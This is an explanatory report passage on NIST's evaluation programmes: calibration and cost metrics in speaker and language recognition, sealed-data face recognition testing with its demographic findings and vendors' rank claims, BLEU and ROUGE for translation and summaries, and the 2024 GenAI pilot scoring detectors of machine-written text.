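NIST calculates the cost twice. The actual cost uses the threshold log β, which is right if the system's scores are true log-likelihood ratios. The minimum cost uses the threshold that gives the lowest cost, chosen after the answers are known. The difference between the two costs is a measure of calibration. If a developer added 3 to every score, the DET curve, the equal error rate and the minimum cost would stay the same, but the actual cost would usually rise because the system would accept too many trials.

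Two entries by a University of Zurich team in the 2024 audio-visual track show how much the choice of metric matters. One used only faces, while the other combined faces and voices and was trained on more data. The figures come from Farhadipour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CL-UZH Submission to the NIST SRE 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation*.

| System | Equal error rate | Minimum cost | Actual cost |
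|---|---|---|---|
| Faces only | 17.64% | 0.491 | 0.699 |
| Faces and voices | 8.29% | 0.661 | 0.669 |

The combined system has less than half the equal error rate of the face system, but the face system has the lower minimum cost because it does better where false alarms are rare. The face system is poorly calibrated, however, so the combined system has a slightly lower actual cost. A user who could recalibrate the face system on suitable data might reasonably prefer it.

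Poor calibration of face systems was also a problem in 2021. Most of the leading audio systems were well calibrated, but the audio-visual ones were not. Sadjadi and colleagues traced the errors mainly to the visual component.

Actual cost tests calibration only at the thresholds NIST has chosen. In 2006 NIST therefore added an optional measure for systems that produced likelihood ratios:

C_llr = [average of ln(1 + 1/*r*) over target trials + average of ln(1 + *r*) over non-target trials] / (2 ln 2).

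A system that always outputs *r* = 1, meaning that the recording provides no evidence either way, scores 1. The penalty grows with misplaced confidence. A target trial with a ratio of 1/1,000 adds about ten times as much to the total as one with a ratio of 1. This measure does not depend on assumed costs or a target rate, but NIST kept the detection cost as its main metric.

### Fixed and open training

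A system may win because it has a better algorithm or because its developers have more data. NIST uses two training conditions to separate these causes. In the fixed condition, all teams train on the same specified recordings, while in the open condition they may add any other data, including private collections. The 2019 audio-visual evaluation had only an open condition, and participants at its closing workshop asked for the fixed condition to return. Since 2021, the fixed condition has been required and the open one optional.

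*Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24* (Barahona, Silnova and colleagues, 2025), from the ABC consortium, which includes the Brno group, shows how much training data can affect accuracy. A network trained on the main fixed data set, which holds telephone speech from 6,867 people, had an equal error rate of 10.41% and a detection cost of 0.695. A network of the same depth, trained first on online videos of 111,284 people and then on the telephone speech, reached 7.59% and 0.562. The networks also differed in one layer, so data may not account for the whole gain.

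More audio did not always help. The same researchers adapted a large model trained on 436,000 hours of multilingual speech without speaker labels. Its equal error rate was 11.69%, worse than that of their best fixed systems. They attribute the success of the video data to its variety of speakers.

### What each change of data exposed

In the telephone recordings that NIST used until 2003, a target speaker sometimes used the same handset for enrolment and test. From 2004, every target trial involved two different phone numbers, and the data mixed landline and mobile calls. In the tests with the most enrolment speech, the best 2004 system did worse than the best systems of the two previous years, probably because earlier systems had partly recognised the telephone. Doddington, Przybocki and colleagues (2000) had already identified handset type and noise as factors affecting performance in *NIST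 Speaker Recognition Evaluation*.

The best equal error rate fell by about half from 2004 to 2005. To check whether the 2005 recordings were simply easier, some teams ran their 2004 systems on them. Those systems did slightly better than they had the year before, so easier recordings explained only a small part of the improvement. Matějka and colleagues later extended this comparison to five generations of methods and eight data sets. For each test, they trained every method only on data available by that year. They found that NIST's data had become harder over time and that the methods had improved. The training data available in 2006 was already enough to make the neural networks of a decade later useful, so more data doesn't fully explain the later progress.

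Early in 2016, the Brno group did very well in a contest not run by NIST, using features from a neural network trained to distinguish speech sounds. To the group's "bitter surprise", the same features did badly in that year's NIST evaluation, where the test languages differed from those in the development data. NIST's 2021 test included trials in which the same person spoke one language at enrolment and another in the test. The change of language made only a small difference to one of the best systems at low false alarm rates. That system did best in English, for which it had the most training data, then in Cantonese, and worst in Mandarin, for reasons that remain unclear.

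In 2004 the best system did noticeably worse with 30 seconds of test speech than with a whole side of a conversation (about two and a half minutes). NIST later varied the length of the speech within a single test, from 10 to 60 seconds in 2021 and from 5 to 60 seconds in 2024.

NIST added sound from online-style videos to its speaker recognition evaluations in 2018 and images in 2019. In 2021 a leading system recognised speakers better from video sound than from telephone calls, probably because the sound quality was higher and conditions in the videos changed little. It did worse when the enrolment recording came from one source and the test recording from the other, especially at low false alarm rates, which count most in the metric. Combining voice and face recognition reduced errors substantially, even when one was much less reliable than the other.

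Averaging can hide such effects if one group dominates the trials. In 2021, for instance, there were more than three times as many female speakers as male. NIST therefore groups the audio trials by sex, by whether the languages match and by whether the sources match, calculates the cost for each group, and weights the groups equally.

### The 2024 speaker evaluation

The most recent evaluation, SRE24, ran from September to November 2024. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 teams from 26 sites took part. The recordings were new and came from Tunisian Arabic, French and English speakers outside North America, who made phone calls, filmed themselves and supplied selfies.

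There were three tracks. In the audio track, enrolment and test speech could each come from a phone call or a video. In the optional visual track, systems compared a selfie with a video. In the audio-visual track, they received a selfie, a speech sample and a video. Some recordings contained several speakers, and the target person was not always visible in the test video. Systems received either one or three enrolment samples, each lasting about 10, 30 or 60 seconds.

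Greenberg and colleagues report four main results:

- Systems that combined sound and images did significantly better than systems that used only one of them.
- Unrestricted training data brought significant gains in the audio track. In 2021 the gains had been slight.
- The amount of enrolment speech mattered less than the organisers had expected. Some systems even did better with three 10-second samples than with three 60-second ones.
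- Systems built on a single model were competitive with combinations of several models.

Training may explain the result for short samples, since developers often train networks on clips of only a few seconds. When Barahona and colleagues lengthened the clips in the last stage of training from 10 to 40 seconds, their equal error rate fell from 7.59% to 6.47%. Cumani, Silnova and colleagues (2025) found in *Analysis of the ABC Classification Backends for NIST SRE24* that calibrating scores according to the recording conditions reduced the harm from mismatched sources, but that a common technique for normalising scores was ineffective.

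The organisers returned to the audio results in *Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Singer, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026). They analysed the effects of the amount of enrolment speech, the number of samples, the source, the language, multiple speakers and combining systems, and discussed which approaches seemed most successful and where the series might go next. The Odyssey 2026 conference on speaker and language recognition held a special session on the same data. Its call for papers, *NIST SRE24 Deeper Analysis*, invited participants to go beyond "tweaking parameters and adding yet another system to their fusion".

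### Language recognition and its average cost

Identifying the language of a recording is also a detection task, but it has many targets. NIST ran its first test in 1996, found too little interest to hold tests often, and resumed in 2003. The latest Language Recognition Evaluation took place in 2022 and covered 14 languages and varieties, most of them African. *The 2022 NIST Language Recognition Evaluation* (Lee, Greenberg and colleagues, 2023) lists 16 teams from 21 organisations in 13 countries.

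For each recording, a system returned 14 scores, one per language. The scorer treated each language in turn as the target and measured how often the system missed it. It also measured the false alarm rate separately for each of the 13 other languages. With *N* languages, the average cost is

C_avg = (1/*N*) × sum over targets *T* of [C_miss × P_target × P_miss(*T*) + C_fa × (1 − P_target) × (average of P_fa(*T*, *L*) over the other languages *L*)].

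The metric gives every language equal weight, although the number of test recordings per language ranged from 383 to 2,769. NIST set both error costs at 1, calculated results for target rates of 50% and 10%, normalised them, and averaged the two.

The average can hide frequent confusion between two languages. Suppose a system misses 30% of Zulu recordings and labels 26% of Xhosa recordings as Zulu, but never mistakes any other language for Zulu. Averaged over the 13 other languages, its false alarm rate for Zulu is only 2%. At a target rate of 50%, Zulu's cost is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.16, or 0.32 after normalising. Anyone who needs to tell Zulu from Xhosa would care more about the 26%, so NIST also reports results for pairs of languages.

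In the fixed condition, the teams' costs ranged from 0.11 to 0.73, and the best systems were well calibrated. Six of the seven teams that also entered the open condition did better there. The four leading systems had the most trouble within three groups: the Arabic varieties; two kinds of South African English; and Ndebele, Tsonga, Venda, Xhosa and Zulu. Longer recordings helped a great deal up to about 15 to 20 seconds, and less after that.

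Oromo and Tigrinya were the easiest languages to detect. Lee and colleagues also found that languages were easier to detect in broadcasts than in phone calls. All the Oromo and Tigrinya recordings were broadcasts from a separate collection made in Ethiopia, so the systems may have recognised the recording conditions as well as the languages, as earlier speaker recognisers may have recognised the handset.

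### Participation and the intelligence agencies

Fewer teams now enter the full speaker evaluations. The evaluations had 27 participants in 2005 and 39 registered organisations or teams in 2006, but 15 teams in 2021 and 11 in 2024. Part of the recent fall reflects larger consortia, since the number of organisations behind the teams rose from 23 to 26 between 2021 and 2024.

Interest in speaker recognition seems to have held up. NIST's online challenge on telephone speech attracted 67 organisations in 2019. Its successor received more than 4,400 submissions from 33 teams between August 2020 and December 2021. The TidyVoice Challenge, a rival contest on recognising speakers across languages, had 42 teams in 2026.

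The full evaluation requires more of its participants. Under the 2024 rules, teams needed experience from an earlier evaluation or the online challenge. They had to enter both the audio and the audio-visual tracks, describe their systems in detail, and send someone to a workshop in Puerto Rico. Entry was free, but teams had to cover the cost of the work and travel. In 2014, NIST tried an easier format, giving participants ready-made numerical summaries of recordings instead of audio. That contest drew about twice as many participants as the 2012 evaluation, according to *The NIST 2014 Speaker Recognition i-Vector Machine Learning Challenge*.

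The TidyVoice Challenge's *Challenge Description* also argues that NIST's recordings are proprietary, which makes research harder to reproduce, and that its evaluations have covered too few languages. Access is slow. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which collects the recordings, published the 2022 language test data only in February 2026 (Greenberg, Walker and colleagues, 2026, *2022 NIST Language Recognition Evaluation Test and Development Sets*). The complaint about languages is more justified for the speaker tests than for the language tests.

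To make participation less risky, NIST does not name winners or losers. Teams may publish their own results, but they may not advertise their rank or compare themselves with named rivals without those rivals' permission. Przybocki and colleagues explain that this lets groups try risky techniques without fear of public embarrassment. But a prospective buyer cannot learn from NIST's report which company's system did best.

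US defence and intelligence bodies have stayed closely involved. The 2021 speaker report has five authors. Two work for the Department of Defense, which also sponsors the work of a third, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, paid for speaker recognition research at Brno and its partners between 2009 and 2011. Participants in the 2022 language test could train their systems on recordings from IARPA's Babel programme, and the fixed training data for the 2021 and 2024 speaker tests included material from its Janus programme.

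The metric also fits these agencies' work. A target rate of 0.5% suits someone searching many calls for a few known voices, but not a bank checking its customers' identity by phone, since most callers are who they claim to be. Other users have still benefited from the agencies' interest. Barahona and colleagues observe that most speaker recognition research uses audio from online videos and neglects telephone speech, which NIST has continued to test.

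## Testing submitted software on sealed data: face recognition

In the speaker tests, teams run their own systems on NIST's recordings and return the scores. For face recognition, developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on photographs that never leave the agency. Because developers cannot study these photographs even after the test, NIST can reuse them for years and compare new software with old.

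The tests grew out of a research programme called FERET. NIST lists further rounds in 2000, 2002, 2006 and 2010 before the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) of 2013. Companies then asked for more frequent testing, as the government technology news site GCN (2018) reported, and since 2017 developers have been able to submit software at any time. In July 2023 NIST split the FRVT in two. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers software that establishes identity. The Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers other processing of face images, such as estimating a person's age or detecting a passport photo that blends two faces.

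### How a submission works

A submission goes through these steps:

1. The developer signs a participation agreement. Entry is free and open to companies, universities and research institutes, but not to anonymous participants.
2. The developer compiles the algorithm into a software library that fits NIST's published interface, runs it on a small set of validation images, and sends NIST the encrypted library with its outputs.
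3. NIST runs the library on the same validation images and checks that the outputs are identical.
4. NIST times the software and asks for a faster version if it is too slow.
5. NIST runs the full test on the sealed photographs.
6. NIST adds the results to a report on all developers' algorithms and republishes it.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) sets out the rules that keep the data sealed. The software may use only the computer's main memory. If it tries to contact a server, NIST stops all tests for the organisation that submitted it, deletes that organisation's reports and may disclose the violation. This rule excludes any system that runs only on its developer's servers, as many large language models do. The software also may not learn from the photographs, and NIST supplies no training data, because customers almost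 always use face recognition software as delivered.

NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* also protects developers by requiring NIST to keep their software confidential as business information and use it only for the agreed test. In return, NIST publishes all the results under the developer's name. A developer can withdraw unnoticed only before NIST receives the software, so it cannot see its score before deciding whether to take part.

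### Misses and false alarms in checks and searches

Face recognition software finds the face in a photograph and converts it into a template, a list of numbers related to the person's identity. It calculates a similarity score for two templates and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. A one-to-one check compares two photographs, such as a photo of a traveller and their passport photo. A search compares one photograph with a gallery, a database of enrolled people. NIST uses different names for the error rates of the two tasks.

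| | One-to-one check | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | False non-match rate (FNMR): the share of same-person pairs that score below the threshold | False negative identification rate (FNIR): the share of searches for enrolled people that do not return the right person at or above the threshold |
| False alarms | False match rate (FMR): the share of different-person pairs that score at or above the threshold | False positive identification rate (FPIR): the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return anyone at or above the threshold |

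In the one-to-one test, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the false match rate equals a fixed value, such as one in a million, and compares the miss rates, rather than combining these errors into a detection cost as it does for speaker recognition. It has to set the thresholds itself because developers use different scales. Some scores run from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000, and none can serve as a probability.

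Customers therefore cannot learn from the results what error rate to expect at a product's default threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 policy report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a dispute over one such default. The American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's Rekognition software at its default threshold of 80%, and the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots of other people. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99% for police use.

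Police investigators often use no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, say 50, and a person reviews them. Every search for somebody outside the gallery produces wrong candidates, so the false alarm rate is 100% for every algorithm. For this use, NIST reports how often the right person appears at the top of the list.

### One in a million against 12 million faces

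A false match rate that is harmless in a one-to-one check can make a search useless. Suppose the rate is one in a million and the gallery holds *N* = 12 million people, none of whom is the person in the photograph. The expected number of false matches is

*N* × FMR = 12,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 12.

The false alarm rate counts a search only once, however many wrong people it returns. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the formula

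FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^*N*,

which comes to 99.9994% here. When *N* × FMR is far below 1, FPIR is roughly equal to it. To raise a false alarm in only one search in 1,000 on this gallery, an algorithm would therefore need a false match rate of about one in 12 billion.

The formula assumes that a search consists of *N* separate comparisons. Most algorithms work this way, but a significant minority adjust their scores so that the false alarm rate stays about the same as the gallery grows. NIST can measure the false alarm rate of those algorithms only by running actual searches.

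### How accurate the software has become

Errors in NIST's tests have roughly halved every two years for several decades, according to the Federation of American Scientists. From 2020 to 2025, the lowest miss rate in mugshot searches fell by a factor of five, which is close to that pace. In one-to-one checks of good photographs, it fell by a factor of three, or halved about every three years.

In early 2025, the best search algorithm missed one in 2,000 enrolled people when searching a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots, and it raised false alarms in 0.3% of searches. If it compares faces one by one, its false match rate must have been about one in 530 million comparisons.

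The table gives one-to-one results from October 2026, when NIST's list covered 451 developers. The figures come from *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a summary of NIST's results by Neurotechnology, which is itself a participant.

| Photographs compared | False match rate | Lowest miss rate | Median miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
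| Visa photo and border photo, heads turned at least 45 degrees apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo and kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The best algorithms now cope well with turned heads and photos from border officers' webcams, but the typical one does not. When matching one border photo to another, the median algorithm misses about 17 times as many people as the best. Kiosks take pictures without an operator, so many faces tilt downwards or lie partly outside the frame, and even the best algorithm misses one person in 30 in these pictures.

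IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, reported in August that it ranked first in most categories of the search test, including searches of 12 million mugshots. It also reported that its errors in matching visa and border photos had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 submission.

### The 2019 demographic study

By 2019, critics of face recognition often cited two studies that had found poor accuracy on black women. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka point out in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) that those studies tested software that guesses a person's sex, which works differently from software that recognises people. NIST tested recognition directly, running 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people.

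The photographs came from four US government collections: mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshot collection recorded race. For the others, NIST used country of birth as a stand-in and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

Two choices in the method had a large effect on the results. NIST applied one threshold to everybody, as nearly all real systems do, whereas many academic studies had compared groups' miss rates at equal false match rates, which hides any gap in false matches. The choice of which pairs of people to compare also mattered, because software confuses similar people more often than random ones. A Department of Homeland Security study of a leading commercial algorithm had found a false match rate about 100 times higher for pairs of the same age, sex and race than for random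 pairs.

The main finding was that groups differed far more in false alarms than in misses. False alarm rates often varied by a factor of 10 to more than 100, and most algorithms had such gaps:

- In the application photographs, the rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe.
- Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces.
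- In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates, and rates were also raised for African Americans and Asians.
- Women's rates were two to five times men's in one-to-one checks.
- Rates were higher for children and old people than for middle-aged adults.

Miss rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3, and the pattern depended on the algorithm and the photographs. In the mugshots, Asians and American Indians had the highest miss rates and black people the lowest. Grother and colleagues thought the time between a person's photographs might explain this, since ageing causes many misses. In the border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher miss rates. Miss rates differed more between algorithms than between groups, with overall rates from below 0.5% to above 10%, so a buyer could reduce misses for every group by choosing an accurate algorithm.

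Some search algorithms, including ones from Idemia and NEC, had no detectable gap in false alarms. Their false alarm rates also stayed about constant as the gallery grew. Large gaps are therefore avoidable in face searches.

NIST did not try to establish causes or relate errors to skin tone. The results for Chinese developers suggest that training data matter. An algorithm trained on few faces from a group may not learn to tell its members apart. Poor photography probably explains many of the gaps in misses. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives the examples of underexposed dark skin, overexposed fair skin, and cameras at the wrong height for very tall or short people. Better cameras would not remove the gaps in false alarms, which appear even in excellent portraits.

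The two kinds of error also harm different people. A traveller whom the software fails to recognise at a passport gate can usually try again. In a search for visa fraud, a false alarm can lead to a false accusation, detention or deportation.

### What the current demographic tables show

NIST now compares one-to-one false match rates for 50 groups, one for each combination of five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. It pairs good portraits of people from the same group and sets each threshold so that the overall false match rate is about one in 33,000.

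The Federation of American Scientists analysed the March 2025 table and found that the top algorithm wrongly matched West African women over 65 about once in 50 comparisons and East European men aged 35 to 50 about once in 15,000. The unrounded rates differ by a factor of 358. This is the extreme case, and the ratio is uncertain because both groups are small. Among the ten best algorithms, the false match rate was on average 23 times as high for West Africans as for East Europeans, 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35.

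The absolute number of errors has fallen over the years, but large relative gaps remain. Some leading developers have narrowed their gaps across successive versions, while others' gaps have widened. The measured gaps may also partly reflect differences between countries in cameras or in the number of photographs filed under the wrong name. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told the Federation that, in practice, his company had seen a racial gap of about 1.5 times. He did not refer to published data, and his company sells the software.

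NIST runs searches against a gallery of about 350,000 people in eight groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, includes an example in which the false alarm rate is about 200 times as high for East Asian women, and about 19 times as high for West African women, as for East European women. In another example, no group's rate is more than three times that of East European women.

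These ratios depend partly on who is in the gallery, since a larger group offers more chances of a false match. The gallery holds 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. If an algorithm compared faces one by one and made false matches only within each group, the larger number of East Asian women would account for a factor of about 3.4. The ratio per comparison would then be about 60. The same correction would raise the West African ratio from 19 to about 50. NIST recommends the search table for comparing algorithms on this gallery and warns users not to apply it to others.

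### Unrealistic photographs and missing operators

Most of NIST's photographs show cooperative people facing a camera, but police often search with a frame from a surveillance video. The 2019 study used no surveillance or internet pictures, and a critic complained that such results "don't translate to everyday scenarios". Grother and colleagues replied that gaps in false alarm rates appeared even in high-quality images, and that the border photographs already fell short of quality standards. They added that the FBI and other agencies had worked since the 1990s to ensure that real mugshots were good portraits. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, reports NIST tests on webcam pictures, side views and press photographs, and NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* covers tests on video.

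This reply is convincing for border control but much less convincing for criminal investigations. Nobody has a large collection of poor-quality photographs with known identities and demographic records, so the size of the demographic gaps for such photographs is unknown. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition by March 2026. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face.

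The police had no other evidence against Gatlin, which points to a second limit. NIST tests the software without the person who reads its output. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images the software often put the right person first, but with a score too weak to distinguish from a false match, so a human had to decide. People vary widely in how well they make this decision. Grother and colleagues left human reviewers out of their demographic study, although NIST has published separate research on how accurately forensic examiners compare faces. The tests also leave out how people interact with the camera, which the Department of Homeland Security studies with volunteers.

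NIST advises system owners to "know their algorithm" and measure its accuracy on their own photographs, with the help of a testing laboratory if necessary. The advice is also sound because developers may submit prototypes that they do not sell. But a police force that lacks photographs with verified identities would find it hard to follow.

### Limits on repeated submissions

Developers can still tune their software to sealed data to some extent by hill climbing, which means using the results of each submission to adjust the next. NIST therefore limits how often they may submit, which also saves computing time. In 2025 the limit was one submission every four months in the main tracks. According to Neurotechnology, developers can now submit every three months for one-to-one checks, with more than one algorithm allowed each time.

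With only three or four rounds a year, developers can learn much less from their results than the speech teams could from hourly tests. The Federation of American Scientists considers it especially unlikely that developers have fitted their software to NIST's data, because the collection is large and private. However, the limit on rounds means the published results may lag behind a developer's latest software.

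### How vendors use the rankings

Different companies lead the many rankings in NIST's tables. In February 2023, Idemia led on 12 million mugshots, NEC on mugshots taken at least 12 years apart, SenseTime on webcam pictures, and CloudWalk on visa and border photos, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. Several vendors can therefore truthfully claim first place, and others can do so by limiting the comparison.

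The US company ROC (2025) advertised itself as the "#1 Western vendor" in a border category in which it ranked third in the world. Earlier that year it had announced that it was number one in accuracy for law enforcement, border security and travel. Biometric Update's *ROC biometrics post 'best in the West' accuracy on latest NIST FRTE* shows that ROC led in particular categories but came second among Western companies on average error. Innovatrics, a competitor, published a chart comparing itself with "selected" vendors. Coverage can also emphasize improvement rather than rank, as in Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*, which reports a rise from 289th place to 178th.

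NIST lets face recognition vendors advertise their rank, although it forbids teams in its speaker tests to do so. Under its 2021 agreement, vendors may use their results as they wish, provided they print a sentence stating that NIST does not endorse any product or company. Innovatrics printed the sentence under its chart. This corrects the impression that NIST approves of the product, but readers cannot learn from it how many other rankings exist or who leads them.

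Testing on sealed data also does not prevent claims that go beyond the measurements. IDEMIA Public Security told customers that its "top tier" fairness result meant they could be confident of complying with the world's most demanding AI regulations. NIST's tables report the size of the gaps between groups but do not set a legal limit. In 2019, Grother and colleagues noted that nobody had formally specified how large a gap would be tolerable in any use of biometrics.

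Buyers can avoid most of these problems by looking up the category closest to their own use and comparing error rates instead of ranks. On mugshots in October 2026, Neurotechnology's miss rate was 0.22% and the lowest was 0.20%, a difference of two people in 10,000.

### Age estimation

FATE includes a test of software that estimates age from a photograph, which shops and websites can use to check whether a customer is old enough. Its main metric is the mean absolute error, the average difference between estimated and true age. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested six algorithms on about 11 million photographs from visa, arrest, border and immigration records. On a set of visa photographs that NIST had used in 2014, the lowest mean error had fallen from 4.3 to 3.1 years. By August 2025, Hanaoka and colleagues had detailed results for 33 algorithms.

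No algorithm in the 2024 report was best in every case. For people aged 18 to 24, Incode's algorithm had a mean error of 2.7 years on mugshots, compared with 3.6 for Neurotechnology's. On border photographs, Incode's error was 4.5 years and Neurotechnology's was 3.4. Accuracy also depended on sex, region of birth, image quality and age.

NIST also simulates a rule called Challenge 25, because a mean error does not show how many children would pass an age check. The rule requires customers who appear to be under 25 to prove their age by other means. A false alarm occurs when the software judges a person aged 14 to 17 to be over 25. In May 2026 the German company Dermalog had the lowest false alarm rate, 1.7% plus or minus one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The newest algorithms also had smaller demographic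 gaps than their predecessors.

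## Scoring generated text, images and code

Generated text and images are harder to score than face recognition, which has one right answer for each pair of photographs. A translation, summary or picture has many acceptable versions, and two good ones may have little in common. NIST first faced this difficulty in machine translation, where it compared systems' output with human translations. Its current programme for generated text mostly tests whether software can tell who wrote a text, a question with one right answer.

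### Human judges and BLEU

DARPA's early machine translation tests relied on people to evaluate the output. *Evaluation Campaigns*, a survey of the field, summarises a 1994 paper by White and colleagues on the methods the organisers tried. The standards for grading human translators were hard to apply to machines. The organisers also stopped measuring how productive translators were with the software's help, because the result depended largely on the translators' expertise and editing tools. They kept reading comprehension tests and judgments of adequacy, which concerns meaning, and fluency, which concerns how well the output reads. Doddington (2002) explains that assessors judged adequacy by comparing the output with a high-quality human translation, segment by segment.

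Human assessment takes a long time. In NIST's 2015 round, teams had five days to return their translations of written text, and the human assessment lasted more than three months. Developers who want to rescore a system every hour need an automatic metric.

The best-known one is BLEU, which IBM researchers published in 2001. It measures how much of a system's output also appears in one or more human reference translations. For each length *n*, the scorer calculates *p*ₙ, the share of the output's *n*-word sequences that occur in the reference. A repeated word earns credit only as often as the reference contains it. The usual formula covers sequences of one to four words:

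BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4).

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − *r*/*c*), where *r* is the number of words in the reference and *c* is the number in the output. Without the penalty, a system could score well by returning only the few words it was most likely to get right.

If the reference is "the police arrested two men on Monday" and only single words and pairs are counted, the mistranslation "the police arrested two women on Monday" shares six of its seven words and four of its six pairs with the reference, so it scores √(6/7 × 4/6) = 0.76. The correct translation "on Monday the officers detained two men" shares five words and two pairs, so it scores only √(5/7 × 2/6) = 0.49.

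Such errors can cancel out over a large test. *Correlating Automated and Human Assessments of Machine Translation Quality* (Coughlin, 2003) compared 124 human evaluations with BLEU and a variant called the NIST score. Both scores closely paralleled the human judgments if the data stayed the same or the test was large enough, even with a single reference translation.

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, argued that the field relied too heavily on BLEU, and that a higher score was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. One of their two counterexamples came from NIST's 2005 Arabic test, where the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU score. NIST had noted that this entry, from Linear B, involved a human in the translation process and was not directly comparable with the others. That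 may explain the disagreement, but a metric should still give a better translation a higher score, whoever produced it.

NIST (2006) kept BLEU as its official metric, though it acknowledged that no single metric reflected every aspect of performance. It also used three other automatic metrics and human assessment that year, but reported only BLEU scores in its public results.

NIST later tested the metrics themselves in a series called MetricsMaTr, comparing their scores with human ratings of adequacy. It used a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings agree completely. With one reference translation, the best new metrics in 2010 reached 0.69 for single segments, 0.84 for documents and 0.92 for whole systems. As with language models' relevance grades, a buyer can use an automatic score to choose between two translation systems, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular sentence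 is right.

### From the quality of a summary to its author

NIST also evaluated summaries, in a series called the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC). People disagree about what belongs in a summary, so several assessors summarised the same articles. An automatic metric called ROUGE then counted how many word sequences from their summaries also appeared in a system's summary. ROUGE mainly penalises omissions, whereas BLEU mainly penalises material that the reference lacks. Neither metric checks facts, so a summary that swaps the names of a company and its buyer still contains all the right words.

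In April 2024, NIST reused DUC's newswire articles for the pilot of its Generative AI programme, GenAI. Teams could enter as generators, whose systems write summaries meant to pass as human-written, or as discriminators, whose systems try to detect the machine-written ones. NIST knows where each summary came from, so the ground truth is much more certain than a judgment of quality. But a summary can pass as human-written and still be false, and NIST took no position on the summaries' accuracy.

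### The area under the curve and the Brier score

A detector gives each text a score from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the text is more likely to be AI-written. The main metric is the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of AI texts that score above a threshold against the share of human texts that do, for every threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to score human texts higher than AI texts.

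Suppose three AI summaries score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two human ones score 0.5 and 0.2. Pairing each AI summary with each human one gives six pairs. The AI summary correctly scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. The Brier score also tests calibration. It is the average squared distance between the score *p* and the truth, which is 1 for AI texts and 0 for human texts:

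Brier = ½ × [average of (1 − *p*)² over AI texts + average of *p*² over human texts].

In the example, the AI part is (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.36)/3 = 0.18, the human part is (0.25 + 0.04)/2 = 0.145, and the Brier score is about 0.16. Lower is better, and a detector that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.25. If the developer divided every detector score by ten, the AUC would stay at 0.83, but the Brier score would rise to 0.44. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would then miss every AI summary.

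### The 2024 pilot

*2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a test in which each generator received a topic and about 25 articles and had to write a summary of at most 250 words for an information analyst. NIST also produced summaries with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Detectors saw the summaries without the articles. There were 172 registrants, but only six generator teams and 11 detector teams took part. The last of the three detector rounds ended in January 2025 and used 1,503 AI summaries and 180 human ones.

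Some detectors were very good, while others failed completely. In the first round, an academic team's detector separated GPT-4's summaries from the human ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. In the last round, an industry team's detector was well calibrated and had an AUC of at least 0.997 against 26 generator entries, including GPT-4. The academic team had also entered a detector that gave almost every summary, human or not, a score near zero.

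The most successful generators came from an academic team and an industry team, both of which also entered detectors. One of the academic team's entries reduced a detector's AUC to 0.008, meaning that the detector rated nearly every human summary as more machine-like than the generated ones. The pilot had no overall winner, because a few generator entries evaded most detectors and a few detectors identified the output of most generators.

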